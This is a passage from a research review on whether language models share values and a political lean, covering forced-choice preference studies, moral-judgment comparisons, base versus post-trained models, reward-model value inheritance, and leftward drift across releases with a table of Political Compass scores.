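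Critics have mostly objected to the forced choices. *Utility Engineering* reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that this finding did not replicate once GPT-4o could answer that it was indifferent. They also gave five leading models 180 survey questions and changed only the order of the options or whether the model answered with a number. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys.

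Indifference is common when models can express it. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), the share of stated preferences that were equal or "depends" ranged from 48% to 100% across 24 models. Forced choices may therefore turn a shared reluctance to choose into apparent preferences, which could make models look either more or less alike. Still, the rankings aren't random. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven recent models, and the estimated values correctly predicted 94% of the choices that weren't used to estimate them. The paper also reports a gap between these rankings and the models' behaviour, so models with the same ranking may still behave differently.

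The evidence for convergence is weaker for moral judgments. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared how 21 models from six developers and a representative sample of Americans rated the wrongness of behaviour in 116 short scenes, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers. The Americans had rated the scenes about a decade earlier. On average, the models judged cruelty, unfairness and restrictions of liberty more harshly than the Americans did, and disloyalty, disobedience and violations of sanctity more leniently. In American surveys, liberals also give more weight to care and fairness.

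For almost every developer, larger and more capable models were further from the average human judgment, but models still clustered by developer instead of converging. Most of OpenAI's models formed their own group, while those from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to human judgments. The sample is small, and Kirgis warns that one survey of people is a weak basis for comparison.

Models could rank outcomes more similarly while still making different moral judgments. For example, if one model rates every disloyal act one point more leniently than another, both will still rank those acts in the same order. Tests of moral views also measure different things. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compared models' descriptions of moral attitudes around the world with survey data. All the models described these attitudes as rather liberal and uniform, with no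 notable differences between models. They shared an error about other people's values, but this doesn't show that they share a moral position.

### Base models and raters

Base models from different developers should already have the political lean if common web text produced it, but the lean should appear or grow during post-training if raters added it.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues made an early comparison in 2023, using 1,498 questions from American opinion surveys. Gurgurov and colleagues report that the study found that base models leaned conservative and that training on human feedback moved models to the left. Weeber and colleagues describe a shift in the same direction, but call the base models less left-leaning rather than conservative. Santurkar and colleagues suspected that the shift came from the people who produced the training examples, who tended to be young, well educated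 and liberal. Barmettler cites later work by Faulborn and colleagues in which base models started near the centre and post-training moved them left.

A base model that is near the political centre on average may still take strong positions. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave 84 unfinished sentences to the base and post-trained versions of a small Llama model. The base version called Medicare for All a disaster and abortion access a right, apparently imitating whatever kind of writer the opening suggested. The post-trained version gave a balanced overview of every political subject. This change resembles the loss of variety on contested topics in Olmo 3. If chatbots from different developers all learned to list the arguments on both sides, that would also make their answers alike.

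Tam suggests that the left-wing lean in other studies may come from questions that don't allow a balanced answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, found the lean in most models when they asked for short essays on each Political Compass statement. The effect of post-training also varies by question. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 and OLMo on seven political questions. The difference was small or moderate on most questions, and post-training reversed the model's position on some.

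Base models also differ in values that have little to do with left-right politics. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined reward models, which are usually built from language models. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, reward models built on Llama tended to favour words like "freedom", while those built on Google's Gemma tended to favour words like "love". The underlying base models had the same tendencies.

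The researchers then trained new reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical human preferences. The gap between the two narrowed, and mostly closed after about 100,000 comparisons. With a Qwen model, a gap remained even then. Training on the same preferences can therefore bring models' values closer, but the results may still differ if developers start from different base models.

Training a model on preferences in one language can also change its politics in others. Weeber and colleagues used preference optimization on English statements from party manifestos to push two models left or right. The models' positions moved almost equally in all five languages tested. English-speaking raters could therefore affect answers in languages they don't speak. The study doesn't show that raters have spread a political lean this way, since the researchers deliberately chose which answers to prefer.

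Barmettler considers post-training the leading explanation and argues that the agreement between Chinese and Western models counts against pretraining data as the cause. That argument is weak because Chinese developers can use the same web archives as American ones, and both groups' models probably draw on much the same German text to answer a question in German. The change from base model to assistant is better evidence for post-training, although it can't separate the effect of raters' preferences from that of example answers or a company's own rules.

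### Teachers and successive releases

A political lean could also come from a teacher model. Chinese models trained on American models' answers might pick up the American models' views on taxes or the environment, while Chinese developers separately controlled what their models wrote about China. This would fit both the Swiss results and those of Buyl and colleagues, but so would shared web text. None of these studies tested whether a teacher model was the cause. A researcher could do so by giving a political questionnaire to DeepSeek's R1, the Qwen models trained on its answers, and the original Qwen models. If training had moved the Qwen models' answers closer to R1's, and not merely to the left, the teacher would be the likely cause.

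If optimization strengthened the left lean with every generation, each generation of models should be further left than the last. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi report a leftward shift in later models from most developers. Their scores run from −10 to 10, and negative scores indicate economically left or socially liberal positions.

| Developer | Economic score, older to newer | Social score, older to newer |
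|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini | −3.0, −0.6, −0.4, −6.2 | −6.4, −0.5, −3.2, −6.3 |
| Google: Gemini 1.0 Pro, 1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash | −6.6, −1.9, −5.1 | −6.9, −3.6, −5.1 |
| Meta: Llama 2, 3, 4 | −2.0, −4.6, −6.4 | −1.2, −4.6, −4.7 |

Only Meta's models moved steadily in one direction. OpenAI's and Google's moved towards the centre and then back. The figures for Anthropic are doubtful, because Claude 2.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have identical scores on both scales, possibly through a copying error. Weeber and colleagues also cite a study that found ChatGPT becoming less left-wing over time.

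Barmettler's even split across 12 pairs is stronger evidence against steady drift than the lack of a statistically significant trend alone would be. If three-quarters of updates moved models left, the test would detect the trend only 39% of the time, but six or fewer leftward moves out of 12 would occur only about 5% of the time. If nine in ten updates moved models left, six or fewer would occur about once in 2,000 tries. A small or recent drift remains possible, as does one limited to a few companies.
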